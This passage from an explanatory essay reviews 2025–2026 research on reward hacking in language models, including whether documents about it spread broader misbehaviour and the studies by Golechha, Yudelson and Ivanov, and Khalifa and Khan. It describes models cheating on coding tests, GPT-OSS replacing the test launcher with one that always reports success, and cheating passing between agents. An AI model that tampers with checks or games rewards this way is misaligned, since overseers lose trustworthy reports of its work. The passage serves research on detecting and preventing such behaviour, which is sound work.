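In all three of these studies, the researchers told the model about the shortcuts before it used them, which saved time but might also have affected the results. Documents that discuss reward hacking could teach a model to see it as a trait of badly behaved AI systems, and training would then reinforce the other traits of such systems too. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone increased misbehaviour in two of their four models, before any reinforcement learning. They report that Anthropic saw no such increase. Another 2025 study by Anthropic found that training on documents about reward hacking can change how often a model hacks its reward.

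In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments. Both models discovered shortcuts without being told about them, and they also cheated more often in some environments they had not seen before. Yet their rates of wider misbehaviour were about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

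When the models were told that cheating was evil and forbidden, they kept cheating but still did not become broadly misaligned. If cheating against instructions always damaged a model's character, this version should have produced the most misbehaviour. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, because they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code.

The result does not prove that prior knowledge causes the spread, because Yudelson and Ivanov also used different models, more varied shortcuts and almost exclusively software tasks. They suspect that their models learned a collection of specific tricks, and say their training may have been too weak to teach anything more general. A direct test would train the same model in the same environments with and without the documents, then compare the two versions once they had learned to cheat equally often.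 That may be hard with Claude, which reportedly seldom found the shortcuts without help.

Published results may also exaggerate the effect. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce wider misbehaviour through reward hacking failed and went unpublished. This is hearsay, but the mixed results of replications make it plausible.

### What a passing test leaves unchecked

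Checkable rewards are still better than an AI judge where a reliable check exists. Flattery and confident prose do not affect a unit test, and in Wang's maths experiment only the correct answers produced a measurable gain. But a test checks only what its author included. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding only final answers lets a model guess and then invent the reasoning. If the expected answer is wrong, an honest solution earns no reward, and the model may be able to earn one only by cheating.

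The test also has to run somewhere the model cannot change. Yudelson and Ivanov built one environment with many tests that a model could neither overwrite nor special-case, and they expected that evading them would take real reasoning. GPT-OSS instead replaced the program that launched the tests with one that always reported success. Impossible test cases can help expose such tampering, as Wahi's canaries did, as long as the system investigates a pass instead of rewarding it.

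Fixing a faulty test may not stop a model from cheating. Using *Countdown-Code*, a set of tasks that scores test results and true correctness separately, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that cheating in 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for the behavior to return during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that cheating can also pass from one agent to another through code, shared memory and written plans, and persist after the original agent has left. A developer who fixes a faulty test therefore also needs to find the solutions that exploited it before other models learn from them.
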